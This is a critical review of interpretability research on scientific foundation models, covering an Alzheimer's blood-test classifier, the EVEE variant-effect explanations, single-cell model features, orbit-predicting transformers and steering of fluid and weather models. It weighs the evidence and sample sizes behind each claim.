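The new people came from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. They differed from the training group mainly in age and in how they were diagnosed, and perhaps also in sample collection and sequencing. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to methylation measurements and to estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

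| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the markers in earlier research. The estimates support this, but 25 people are too few to establish it. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one patient's score from above every control's to below every control's would lower the AUROC by a twelfth, or about 0.08. That is more than the 0.06 difference between fragment length alone (0.78) and all three kinds of measurement together (0.84), so the results can't show whether the combination is better.

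The difference between fragment length and methylation is larger, at 0.23, and could be real even though their intervals overlap heavily. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference, estimated from the published intervals, would run from about −0.09 to 0.55. But both classifiers scored the same people, so their errors may be related. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would only just exclude zero. Calculating the difference directly on the 25 people would give the correct interval, though it would still be wide.

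These intervals probably also leave out the uncertainty from training, because a different group of 81 people might have led to different measurements and weights. At most, the test supports the claim that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's somewhat better than chance in a second cohort, and may do so better than methylation.

Goodfire also tested its final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where the AUROC was 0.51 (0.41–0.62), meaning it couldn't separate people with Parkinson's from controls. The researchers take this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's and might help doctors distinguish the two diseases. The result is evidence against a signal shared by all brain diseases, but it doesn't show that the classifier can tell Parkinson's from Alzheimer's, because it could have given both the people with Parkinson's and the controls high scores. Testing that use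 requires patients with each disease, sampled in the same way.

### What the model uses and what the disease causes

Even if the classifier does use fragment length, Alzheimer's may not be what changes the length. Goodfire acknowledges that length may instead be correlated with something about how the data were collected.

Sample handling is one possible explanation. *Scaling Pleiades*, published by Nebius, which supplies Prima Mente's computing, notes that samples from the same tissue can behave differently depending on how they are handled. Suppose a memory clinic stored patients' blood for several hours before processing it, while a research centre processed the controls' blood at once. If storage changed fragment lengths, a classifier could tell patients from controls by detecting the delay, much as an X-ray model can predict pneumonia from a portable machine's mark on the image.

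The second cohort only partly protects against handling differences between patients and controls. A difference found only in the first study would not help the classifier in the second, but one present in both studies would. Both cohorts are also from Oxford, so they are less independent than cohorts from two countries would be.

Patients and controls may also have differed in other illnesses. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found that people with ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) had a smaller share of fragments between 75 and 250 bp than healthy people, and a larger share between 300 and 400 bp. Matching for age and sex doesn't ensure that two groups have the same amount of vascular disease or take the same medicines.

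### Earlier studies and outside comment

At least one group had looked at fragment length in Alzheimer's, although Goodfire says that nobody had studied it systematically. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 healthy controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 bp, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.451).

The two results are compatible. A comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Goodfire also measured the share of very short fragments in particular regions, which could change while the median over all fragments stayed the same. But the earlier result is a reason to doubt that Alzheimer's causes a large, general change in fragment length.

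The same study linked 102 methylation positions to Alzheimer's, and most correlated with scores on clinical tests. Goodfire summarised methylation over whole regions, so its poor result with methylation may be due to those summaries rather than a lack of signal. But *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a pilot study of Finnish twins, found no significant methylation markers of memory performance. The amount of cell-free DNA and the parts of the genome it covered varied greatly between people, which could also make fragment measurements noisy.

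Independent comment on Goodfire's finding is scarce. Decoding Bio describes it favourably and GEN repeats it, but neither examines how much can be concluded from data on 25 people. Goodfire says in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* that experimental validation is under way and that a publication will follow. Neither company appears to have published results from a larger group by early October 2026. The abstract of a later paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks involving cell-free DNA but contains no claim about Alzheimer's.

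### Choosing which hypotheses to test

Goodfire presents the study's main contribution as hypothesis triage, or deciding which possible explanations to test first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time. Triage can be valuable even if most of the chosen hypotheses are wrong. Suppose one candidate in 100 is real and a laboratory can test 20. Choosing at random would find 0.2 real ones on average. If interpretability raised the share of real candidates among those chosen to one in ten, the laboratory would find two on average.

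It is less clear that finding this hypothesis required interpreting Pleiades. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, and Goodfire compared only three kinds of measurement. A team that ran the same selection procedure on all three could have got the same ranking without an SAE. Interpretability did usefully direct the researchers to a signal they had not expected, but it would help more where there are too many candidates to try or where nobody has thought of them.

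Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a $150 million funding round, calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. A test on 25 people doesn't support the word "major". The research article more accurately describes the work as "an early proof-of-concept".

### What would settle the question

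An established blood test, PrecivityAD2, shows how much more evidence a clinical marker needs. It measures two forms of the protein amyloid and two forms of the protein tau, including p-tau217, to help doctors identify amyloid plaques in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared it in August 2026, according to WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer's disease* (2026). WashU has an interest in the test because its researchers invented the underlying technology. *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the validation included 1,142 adults with symptoms.

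In another validation study, described by Global Neurology Academy, researchers fixed the test's algorithm and threshold in advance, then applied them to a new group of people with cognitive impairment. Measured against brain scans that show amyloid, the test had an AUROC of 0.95 (interval 0.93 to 0.98).

A convincing study of fragment length could follow the same design. Researchers would fix the 11 measurements, their weights and a threshold, then recruit people with memory problems at several hospitals outside Oxford before anyone knew their diagnosis. Every hospital would process blood in the same way and within the same time limit, and the laboratory would sequence samples in random order without knowing who had the disease. Researchers would compare the results with a brain scan or spinal fluid test, since a clinical diagnosis can be wrong. If the width of the interval is inversely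 proportional to the square root of the number of people, a study of about 380 people would narrow it from roughly 0.20 to 0.05 on either side of the estimate.

The same people should also have a p-tau217 test, because fragment length would be useful to doctors mainly if it added information to existing tests. Including patients with Parkinson's, vascular dementia and stroke would show whether the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. According to GEN, Prima Mente is already running Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 UK sites. SANDBOX could supply some of the data if it collects results from these reference tests.

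Doctors also need more from a test than accuracy. The Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Blood Test Could Bring Highly Accurate Diagnosis Into Everyday Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study of whether seeing blood test results improved doctors' diagnoses. Specialists and primary care physicians were each right about 90% of the time after seeing the results.

None of this would show that Alzheimer's causes the change in fragment length. To show that, researchers would need to follow people from before their symptoms began and find out how the disease alters the way DNA breaks up. They could first run a cheaper experiment in which they divide blood from the same person among several tubes, process the tubes after different delays, and see how much the 11 measurements change.

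## Explaining disease-causing genetic variants with probes and a language model

A genetic diagnosis often depends on a single change, called a variant, in a person's DNA. According to Google's *How genome mapping can help researchers better understand disease*, sequencing a patient with a rare disease might turn up 4 million variants, and hundreds or thousands can be left after researchers discard the common ones. A genetic counsellor then looks up the remaining variants in ClinVar, a public database of variants and their effects on health.

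*DeMAG predicts the effects of variants in clinically actionable genes* reports that over three quarters of the variants submitted to ClinVar are "of uncertain significance", meaning that there isn't enough evidence to call them harmful or harmless. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* gives a lower figure, roughly 2 million of 4.2 million, perhaps because it counts a different set of variants. An uncertain result gives a doctor little to act on, and some patients wait years for a diagnosis.

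### How EVEE scores and explains a variant

Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, built the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE), which gives every variant in ClinVar a score and a written explanation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, in *EVEE*, a preprint from April 2026, describe a system with four steps:

1. Run Evo 2, the DNA model, on the reference DNA around the variant and on a copy that contains the change. Subtract one set of embeddings from the other.
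2. Have one probe turn the difference into a probability that the variant causes disease.
3. Have many other probes read known biological functions from the embeddings, such as whether a position is a splice site (where the cell cuts RNA) or part of a protein domain. The change in each reading between the two sequences forms the disruption profile.
4. Give a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) the profile, the score and background on the variant and its gene, and have it write an explanation.

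Suppose the splice-site probe gives 0.95 for the reference sequence and 0.10 for the changed one, while a metal-binding probe's output rises from 0.03 to 0.04. The profile lists −0.85 for splicing and +0.01 for metal binding, and the language model would probably write that the variant disrupts splicing. The dataset published with *EVEE* (2026) contains about 4,900 probe outputs per variant, covering protein structure, chemical modifications and gene regulation in several cell types. *Fine-tuning the ESM2 protein language model to understand the functional impact* (2024) had already compared predicted protein features before and after a mutation.

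### Covariance pooling

One changed base can alter Evo 2's embeddings at many positions, but the probe needs an input of fixed size. The usual solution, averaging over the positions, loses information about which features occur together. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* illustrates why this matters with a protein that binds RNA only where a particular sequence motif sits in an open loop.

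Suppose an RNA has four positions, and the model computes two numbers at each, one for the motif and one for the loop. In sequence A, both numbers are 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. In sequence B, the motif number is 1 at the first position, the loop number is 1 at the third, and the rest are 0. Each number averages 0.25 across the positions in both sequences, although the protein can bind only A. Covariance pooling multiplies the two numbers at each position before averaging, which gives 0.25 for A and 0 for B.

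The full method does this for many pairs of features:

M = (1/T) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

X has one row of activations for each of T positions, and L and R are learned matrices that shorten the rows. Without them, the 4,096 numbers that Evo 2 computes per base would yield nearly 17 million products. M preserves which features occur together but not where they occur.

The best evidence that covariance pooling helps identify harmful mutations comes from MAPS, a related method that applies EVEE's design to a protein model. In the online report *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, Goodfire researcher ching-goodfire compared the two kinds of pooling on 9,841 variants in 60 genes. Covariance pooling raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.933.

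### What the AUROC of 0.997 covers

EVEE's probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-base variants from ClinVar (833,000 in a later version of *EVEE*). It reached 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although its training data included none. Pearce and colleagues report that it beat existing tools across types of single-base variant. It also covers more of the genome than AlphaMissense, a leading protein-based tool, which handles only missense variants (those that swap one amino acid for another).

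An overall AUROC this high is easier to reach than it looks, because a variant's type is a strong clue to whether it is harmful. A variant that creates a premature stop signal is usually harmful, and one that leaves the protein unchanged usually isn't. Suppose a test contains 300 stop variants, all harmful; 500 variants that leave the protein unchanged, all harmless; and 200 missense variants, half of them harmful. A model that scores variants by type alone, giving every missense variant the same intermediate score, gets an AUROC of 0.98 overall but only 0.5 on the missense variants. EVEE's probe could use this cue, since Goodfire's plots show that its embeddings separate variants by type.

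Missense variants are therefore a more demanding test. The 60-gene comparison contained only missense variants and tested each probe on genes it had not trained on. Two established tools, AlphaMissense (0.963) and REVEL (0.949), beat every newly trained probe, including those on Evo 2. These probes had far fewer variants to learn from than EVEE's, so the result doesn't refute the preprint's claim. But the ranking depends on the test, and ching-goodfire accepts only "competitive with" existing tools as a fair description of the new probes.

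Gene identity is another shortcut. Suppose 90 of 100 labelled variants in one gene are harmful, compared with 10 of 100 in another. A model that gives every variant in the first gene the same high score, and every variant in the second the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.90 without using any information about the mutation. To block this shortcut, researchers put each gene, along with others that have similar sequences, entirely in either the training data or the test data. In *MAPS*, ching-goodfire describes EVEE's evaluation as "homology-aware", meaning that it accounts for such similarity.

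For MAPS, the measured benefit of more training data depended on how the data were split. Nearly quadrupling the training data raised the AUROC from 0.945 to 0.965 on validation variants from the training families, but made no reliable difference on unrelated proteins. The 0.991 for insertions and deletions calls for similar caution, because a probe trained without any deletions may still have been trained on other variants in the same genes.

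The ClinVar labels are also a problem, because some rest partly on older prediction tools. *DeMAG* explains that, under the main US guidelines, a laboratory can count a computational prediction of harm as supporting evidence when it classifies a variant. A new tool that repeats the older tools' mistakes will therefore get credit for them. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* likewise criticises current predictors for data circularity. EVEE's probe learned from these labels, although Evo 2 learned from DNA without them. The circularity is probably only partial, because a laboratory can't classify a variant as harmful from one prediction alone.

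Laboratory experiments make it possible to test the score without relying on the labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of mutations in one gene and measure how each affects the protein. Livesey and Marsh (2025) note that comparing scores within a single protein also removes the gene-identity shortcut. Pearce and colleagues report that their probe's performance carried over to such experiments on four genes, BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR. This result is better evidence that the score reflects biology than the 0.997 is.

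Assays have weaknesses too, since they may measure a function unrelated to the disease. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* found that prediction tools rely heavily on how well evolution has preserved a position. The tools predict more damage than the assays do in the buried parts of proteins, and less on the surface.

Results for four well-studied genes also provide little evidence about other genes. Among the 161 proteins for which MAPS had enough test variants, the median AUROC was 0.966, but 19 proteins scored below 0.8.

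### From a good score to one patient's variants

If the scores of harmful and harmless variants formed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.997 would allow a threshold with about 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity, meaning the tool would flag about 97% of harmful variants and wrongly flag about 3% of harmless ones. A doctor's confidence in a flag should then depend on how common harmful variants are among those she submits. The table applies these rates to 10,000 variants.

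| Share harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless and flagged | Share of flagged variants that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 270 | 78% |
| 1% | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 300 | 3% |

When 1% of variants are harmful, three out of four flags are wrong. The last row resembles the case of a patient with 1,000 rare variants, one of which causes the disease. The tool would reduce the list to about 31 and keep the right one 97% of the time. That would save a laboratory a lot of work, but it wouldn't justify telling the patient that any particular one of the 31 is the cause. The top row is more like the case of a variant that a doctor already suspects because the gene fits the symptoms.

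Error rates can be higher in real use than in testing. At a threshold of 0.5, MAPS missed 14.6% of harmful variants and wrongly flagged 8.7% of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of variants were harmful, only about 9% of the variants it flagged would be harmful. *Proteome wide model for human disease genetics* (2025) argues more generally that success on clinical databases can overstate how well a tool will rank the thousands of missense variants in one person's genome.

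### What the written explanations rest on

Goodfire had a language model grade the explanations for 154 variants whose ClinVar entries had at least three review stars, a sign of expert review. The grade combined coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. Explanations written with the disruption profile scored 3.8 out of 5, while those written from the variant's metadata alone scored 2.8.

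The comparison shows that the grader gives explanations higher scores when the writer has the profile, but not that those explanations are true. A profile gives the writer more functions to name, and two of the three criteria, coverage and specificity, reward detail. If the composite is a simple average, an explanation could score 5 on both of these, 1.4 on accuracy, and 3.8 overall. The grader may also make the same mistakes about biology as the writer, and it can't test the claims by experiment.

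Experts have already reviewed the 154 variants, so published accounts of many probably exist, and the language model may have learned them in training. Memory alone doesn't explain the gap, because the metadata-only version had the same chance to recall these accounts, but a profile that mentions splicing could help the model recall the right one. Doctors most need help with variants of uncertain significance, for which there may be no account to recall. A useful control would give the model the profile of a different variant in the same gene. If the grade stayed near 3.8, the grader would be rewarding detail rather than correct information about the variant.

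An explanation can also be correct about the biology without giving the reason for the score. One probe produces the score, others produce the profile, and the language model connects the two afterwards. If the score is high because evolution has preserved the position, but the profile shows a loss of splicing, the text will probably attribute the harm to splicing. A model's written reasoning can similarly be plausible but omit what determined its answer.

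A test on proteins suggests that this gap can be large. ching-goodfire used only the disruption profile to separate harmful from harmless variants and got an AUROC of 0.669. A score from a protein model with no training on the task reached 0.873, and adding the profile raised that by only 0.006. ching-goodfire concludes that the profile is "not the thing that makes the prediction accurate". The test used an older protein model and 18 properties, so EVEE's much larger profiles may contain more of the relevant information, but nobody appears to have published the same test for them.

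Individual entries in a profile can mislead as well. In the same older protein model, the probe for active sites (where an enzyme does its chemical work) had an AUROC of 0.945, but predicting active sites only from which amino acid was at the position gave 0.919. Replacing a histidine with another amino acid can therefore lower the reading even if the histidine was not part of an active site. Readings of how deeply an amino acid is buried depend much more on context. In one harmful variant of the protein GNAI1, those readings changed by 6 to 8 standard deviations.

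Another design builds the explanation into the score. Switzerland Omics (2026) describes the impact score of AlphaGenome, a DNA model from Google DeepMind, as a weighted sum of 16 named biological features, plus an adjustment for insertions and deletions. A reader can see exactly how much each feature added to the score. The explanation is still incomplete, because a second network chooses some of the weights separately for each variant.

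Clinicians can also judge explanations while they work. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes ClinGeX, a language-model system that helps clinicians interpret variants. In one case, a ClinVar submission cited a family as evidence about a variant in the gene LRP6. ClinGeX flagged that the family carried a different variant, and the clinician reported that this prevented a mistake. The developers chose this case to illustrate the system, so it doesn't show how often ClinGeX is right. The clinician could check ClinGeX's claim by reading the submission, but checking a claim that a variant disrupts splicing takes a laboratory experiment.

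Goodfire notes that EVEE's probes can detect only known mechanisms, so a variant that causes disease in a new way may get a misleading or empty profile. It also says that EVEE's predictions and explanations are hypotheses, that experts should review the text and that experiments are the necessary next step. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 3,575 papers that used interpretability methods in genomics and found that only 2.81% tested the resulting insights in the laboratory.

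People can already get these explanations without an expert reviewing them. An independent program, *evee-personalized*, takes the raw data file from a consumer DNA test and returns EVEE's explanation for each variant it finds in ClinVar. The program includes a warning that this isn't medical advice. However, its users may have no symptoms, so harmful variants will be rarer among them than among a clinic's patients, and a larger share of the variants flagged as harmful will be false alarms.

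### Evo 2 in studies of patients' variants

Most researchers who have applied Evo 2 to patients' variants used a simpler score than EVEE's. They compute how probable the model finds each version of the DNA:

Δ = log P(changed sequence) − log P(reference sequence)

If Δ is −4.2, Evo 2 assigns the changed sequence about 1/67 of the reference's probability. Evolution tends to remove harmful changes, so an improbable sequence is more likely to be harmful. The score requires no labelled variants, so the circularity in ClinVar's labels does not affect training.

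Evo 2's accuracy varies. *Beyond the Black Box* applied it to ACVRL1, a gene in which mutations can cause malformed blood vessels. Its AUROC on 309 labelled variants was 0.797, with a wide 95% interval of 0.656 to 0.921 because only 13 were in the benign group. On 39 variants that several tools had scored, Evo 2 reached 0.708 and AlphaMissense 0.935. These results don't test EVEE's trained probe, but they are a reason not to assume that every score based on Evo 2 is as accurate as the 0.997 suggests.

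*Evo 2 Predicts Cardiomyopathy-Associated Variants and Elucidates Their Underlying Mechanisms* reports an AUROC of 0.983 on ClinVar variants in genes linked to cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The researchers also found sparse autoencoder features for protein domains typical of heart muscle, and these features detected mutations already known to disrupt those domains. This links a feature to a particular kind of damage more directly than a written explanation does, but only for damage biologists had already described.

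Other groups use Evo 2 for screening. *Computational Characterization of Pathogenic LMNA Missense Variants* used it to choose variants for detailed simulation. According to the paper, Evo 2 is competitive but not superior on single-base changes in coding DNA, and has an advantage on insertions and deletions, which AlphaMissense can't score. *Foundation-model-guided radiogenomic discovery linking cancer genomes to cancer scans* (2026) used the size of the change in probability as a stand-in for how badly a tumour mutation damages a gene.

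In *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families*, researchers in Italy computed Evo 2 scores as additional evidence for variants they had already identified. Evo 2 was trained only on DNA sequences, but they describe it as combining evolutionary constraint, each gene's tolerance of mutations and existing pathogenicity scores. A reader could therefore think the score reflects more kinds of evidence than it does. If laboratories begin to cite such scores when they submit variants to ClinVar, later tests against ClinVar will partly compare Evo 2 with its own earlier predictions.

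## Gene regulation and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the mechanism

Evo 2 can rank harmful variants above harmless ones by learning which DNA sequences evolution has kept, even if it represents nothing about how a mutation causes disease. This works while new cases resemble old ones, but it may not be enough to predict what happens when a drug switches off a gene, because the drug changes the conditions that produced the training data. Researchers have tested whether accurate models of single cells, planetary orbits and the weather also learn the process behind their data.

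### Genes that are active together

Almost every cell in the body has the same genes but uses only some of them at a time. Single-cell sequencing measures how active each gene is in an individual cell. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on these measurements, Geneformer on about 30 million cells and scGPT on about 33 million. Geneformer's input is a list of each cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT uses the activity levels themselves. Researchers use both models to label cell types and to predict how a cell responds when a gene is disturbed.

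A transcription factor is a protein that turns genes up or down. Suppose transcription factor A turns on genes B and C, which are associated only because A regulates both; B has no effect on C. In 100 cells, A is active in 50, and B and C are active in exactly those 50, so a model that predicts C from B is right in all 100. If a drug then switches off B everywhere, the model predicts that C is off everywhere, but C stays on in the 50 cells where A is active. The model's accuracy falls to 50%, and a company that blocked B to reduce C has chosen the wrong target.

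### Knocking down transcription factors

In the single-author preprint *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for both kinds of knowledge by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. For each SAE feature, Kendiukhov listed the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether the list overlapped with known gene sets more than expected by chance. One feature's list included MKI67, TOP2A and CDK1, which are all involved in cell division. The share of features with at least one match was 45% to 59% across Geneformer's 18 layers and 29% to 34% across scGPT's 12.

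These matches show that the features group related genes. But genes in the same pathway tend to be active together, so a model that had learned only associations would produce matches too.

Kendiukhov also removed 50 Geneformer features one at a time. The model's output changed more for genes that fitted the feature's label than for other genes, by a median factor of 2.36. Part of this difference results from the labelling method, because the label comes from the genes where the feature is most active, and removing the feature affects those genes most directly. In scGPT the factor was 0.98, but that experiment was a poor test because it gave every gene the same activity level instead of its real one.

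The test of regulation used data from an experiment that turned down individual genes in K562 cells, a line of leukaemia cells. It had three steps:

1. Choose 100 genes that the experiment had turned down, including 48 transcription factors with known target genes in a database called TRRUST.
2. For each one, run 20 of the altered cells through Geneformer and find the features whose activity differs clearly from that in unaltered cells.
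3. For each transcription factor, check whether the top genes of those features include more of its known targets than chance would explain.

Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, so Geneformer's activations reflect that something has happened to the cell. But the features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success.

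The SAE had learned its features from K562 cells alone, so it might have lacked features for other kinds of regulation. To check this, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. The best of four layers matched 5 of the 48 factors (10.4%), and the others matched 0, 4 and 1. None of these five was among the original three. Two random sets of those sizes, drawn from the 48, would have no factor in common about 71% of the time, so even these few matches may be due to chance.

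The control is not enough to support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limitation lies in Geneformer itself. It used new SAEs but kept the same altered cells and the same database, which records only a fraction of real regulation. On average, fewer than three features responded to each knockdown, which left few genes to compare with the known targets. Running the same comparison on the raw gene activity would show how much a good model could achieve, since no model could pass the test if a factor's known targets barely change in 20 real cells.

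The test also uses cells that have already responded to the knockdown as input to Geneformer. The input therefore includes any fall in the target genes' expression, and a model could pass without representing what caused it. A more direct test would take an unaltered cell, delete the transcription factor from the input, and compare the model's predicted changes with those in real knockdowns.

Kendiukhov ran the knockdown test only on Geneformer, so the test provides no evidence about scGPT. An earlier study by the same author covered both models and reached a similar conclusion from their attention weights, which control how much the model's representation of one gene draws on another's. The weights reflected which genes were active together, and simple measurements of individual genes predicted regulation better. Together, the studies give good reason to doubt that these models have learned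 much about gene regulation, but they don't prove that the information is absent.

A model can still be useful without the mechanism. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, studied Geneformer, scGPT and scFoundation. It reports features for biological signals and for technical effects of how a laboratory handled the cells. Changing features reduced the technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. A researcher combining samples from two hospitals could use this to remove differences caused by their equipment. The researcher would only need to know which features go with the laboratory. But if one hospital supplied all the diseased cells, removing that hospital's signal could also remove the disease signal.

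### Orbits without Newton's law

Planetary orbits allow a cleaner test, because physicists know the law exactly and can simulate as much data as they need. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

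In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Given the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, the model predicted the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

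To test whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers fine-tuned it on each of 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that had learned the mechanics should be able to solve related problems from a few examples, as a person who knows it can. Instead, the model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

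They then trained the model to predict the force on each planet. For our solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. For a larger set of solar systems, they ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for the model's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. They also trained a control model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in every sample.

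A formula search always returns a formula, and when the model's predictions are poor, that formula will fit their errors. The strange formulas therefore shouldn't be read as laws inside the model. Five different formulas are good evidence that the model did not apply one correct law to this task, but weak evidence about what it did instead.

The control also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions reveal little about its mass, which the force formula needs. The planet pulls its star slightly off centre, but Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), which is less than the steps of about 0.014 AU to which the model rounded positions. Missing masses can't explain the whole failure, though. A planet's mass stays the same along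 its orbit, so the model could have learned it from the forces supplied for our solar system.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal ones. When the researchers trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had apparently learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

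### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training the model had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues probed the trained model's token embeddings and could recover the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents coordinates this imprecisely would struggle to compute distances, and therefore forces. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the model did predict positions accurately, and its later layers may represent the coordinates better than its embeddings do.

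Liu and colleagues built smaller models that read coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so small errors wouldn't build up. Their simulations had one planet and a fixed sun of constant mass, which avoided the problem of unknown masses. The researchers then varied how many past positions each model could read.

Newton's law needs only two. If a is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is the time between observations, then approximately

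next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

For example, a planet might move in a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is 1, with Δt = 0.2. If its current position is (1, 0) and its previous one is (0.980, −0.199), its acceleration is (−1, 0) and the formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199). That matches the true position to three decimal places. A model that reads 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along the curve.

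The table gives the R² for linear probes of each model's activations.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first model therefore represents the force more precisely, and the second the ellipse. These figures come from probes, so they don't show that either model uses the information to make its predictions.

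The model with 100 positions also made better predictions, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between the two by accuracy would pick the one with the poorer representation of Newton's force. Still, Kepler's ellipse is a correct description of one planet orbiting one sun, and nothing in the training data would penalise a model for using it.

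The reply weakens any claim that transformers can't learn such laws. A search may fail because of the format of the training data, the layer researchers examined or their tool. In Geneformer, the number of matched transcription factors ranged from none to five depending on the layer. But Liu and colleagues succeeded because they knew the answer in advance. They limited the model to two positions because Newton's law needs two, and they probed for force because they knew it mattered. Biologists studying an unknown regulatory network don't have this knowledge.

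### Adding a vortex and strengthening a hurricane

Steering experiments on models of fluids and weather give more direct evidence of what a model uses. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) studied Walrus, a foundation model trained on many kinds of physical simulation. They averaged its activations over flows with vortices and over smooth flows, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for "vortex". Subtracting this direction from the activations removed vortices from a simulated flow. This was weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes from one moment to the next, and suppressing all change would also leave the flow smooth. Adding the direction while Walrus simulated a smooth flow was a harder test, and it produced vortices.

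The direction also worked in other systems. In a simulated gas, it added rotation, especially along shock fronts, where vortices would be expected. In a simulated chemical reaction, where fluid vortices have no meaning, it produced spirals. Walrus may therefore represent a general spiral pattern rather than the physics of rotating fluids. Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered flows are physically possible. When they forced a vortex into a flow far from forming one, the pressure and velocity became completely distorted.

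MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, checked the physics. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which was trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. One feature tracked tropical cyclones around the world. In a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021, the storm strengthened when the researchers raised this feature at every six-hour step and weakened when they lowered it.

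In a real hurricane, wind and pressure have to change together. Around the eye, they approximately satisfy

g × dZ/dr = v²/r + f v

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, v is the wind speed, r is the distance from the eye, and f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye, with f = 0.00007 per second, a wind of 50 metres per second needs a push of 0.0535 m/s². A wind of 60 metres per second needs 0.0762 m/s², so a 20% increase in wind requires a 42% increase in the push. A model that had only learned to draw faster winds would break this balance. The altered forecasts largely kept the balance for moderate changes, and largely conserved mass. With the largest increase, 50%, the storm grew unphysically out of control.

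This is the best evidence here that a model uses a physically meaningful representation. It still doesn't show that the feature itself contains the physics, since later layers may have corrected the inconsistencies that the change introduced. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that information about a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure was spread over several GraphCast features. In the model's deeper layers, the feature that best located a cyclone matched its position six hours later more closely than its current position, as one would expect if the model works out the storm's movement across its layers.

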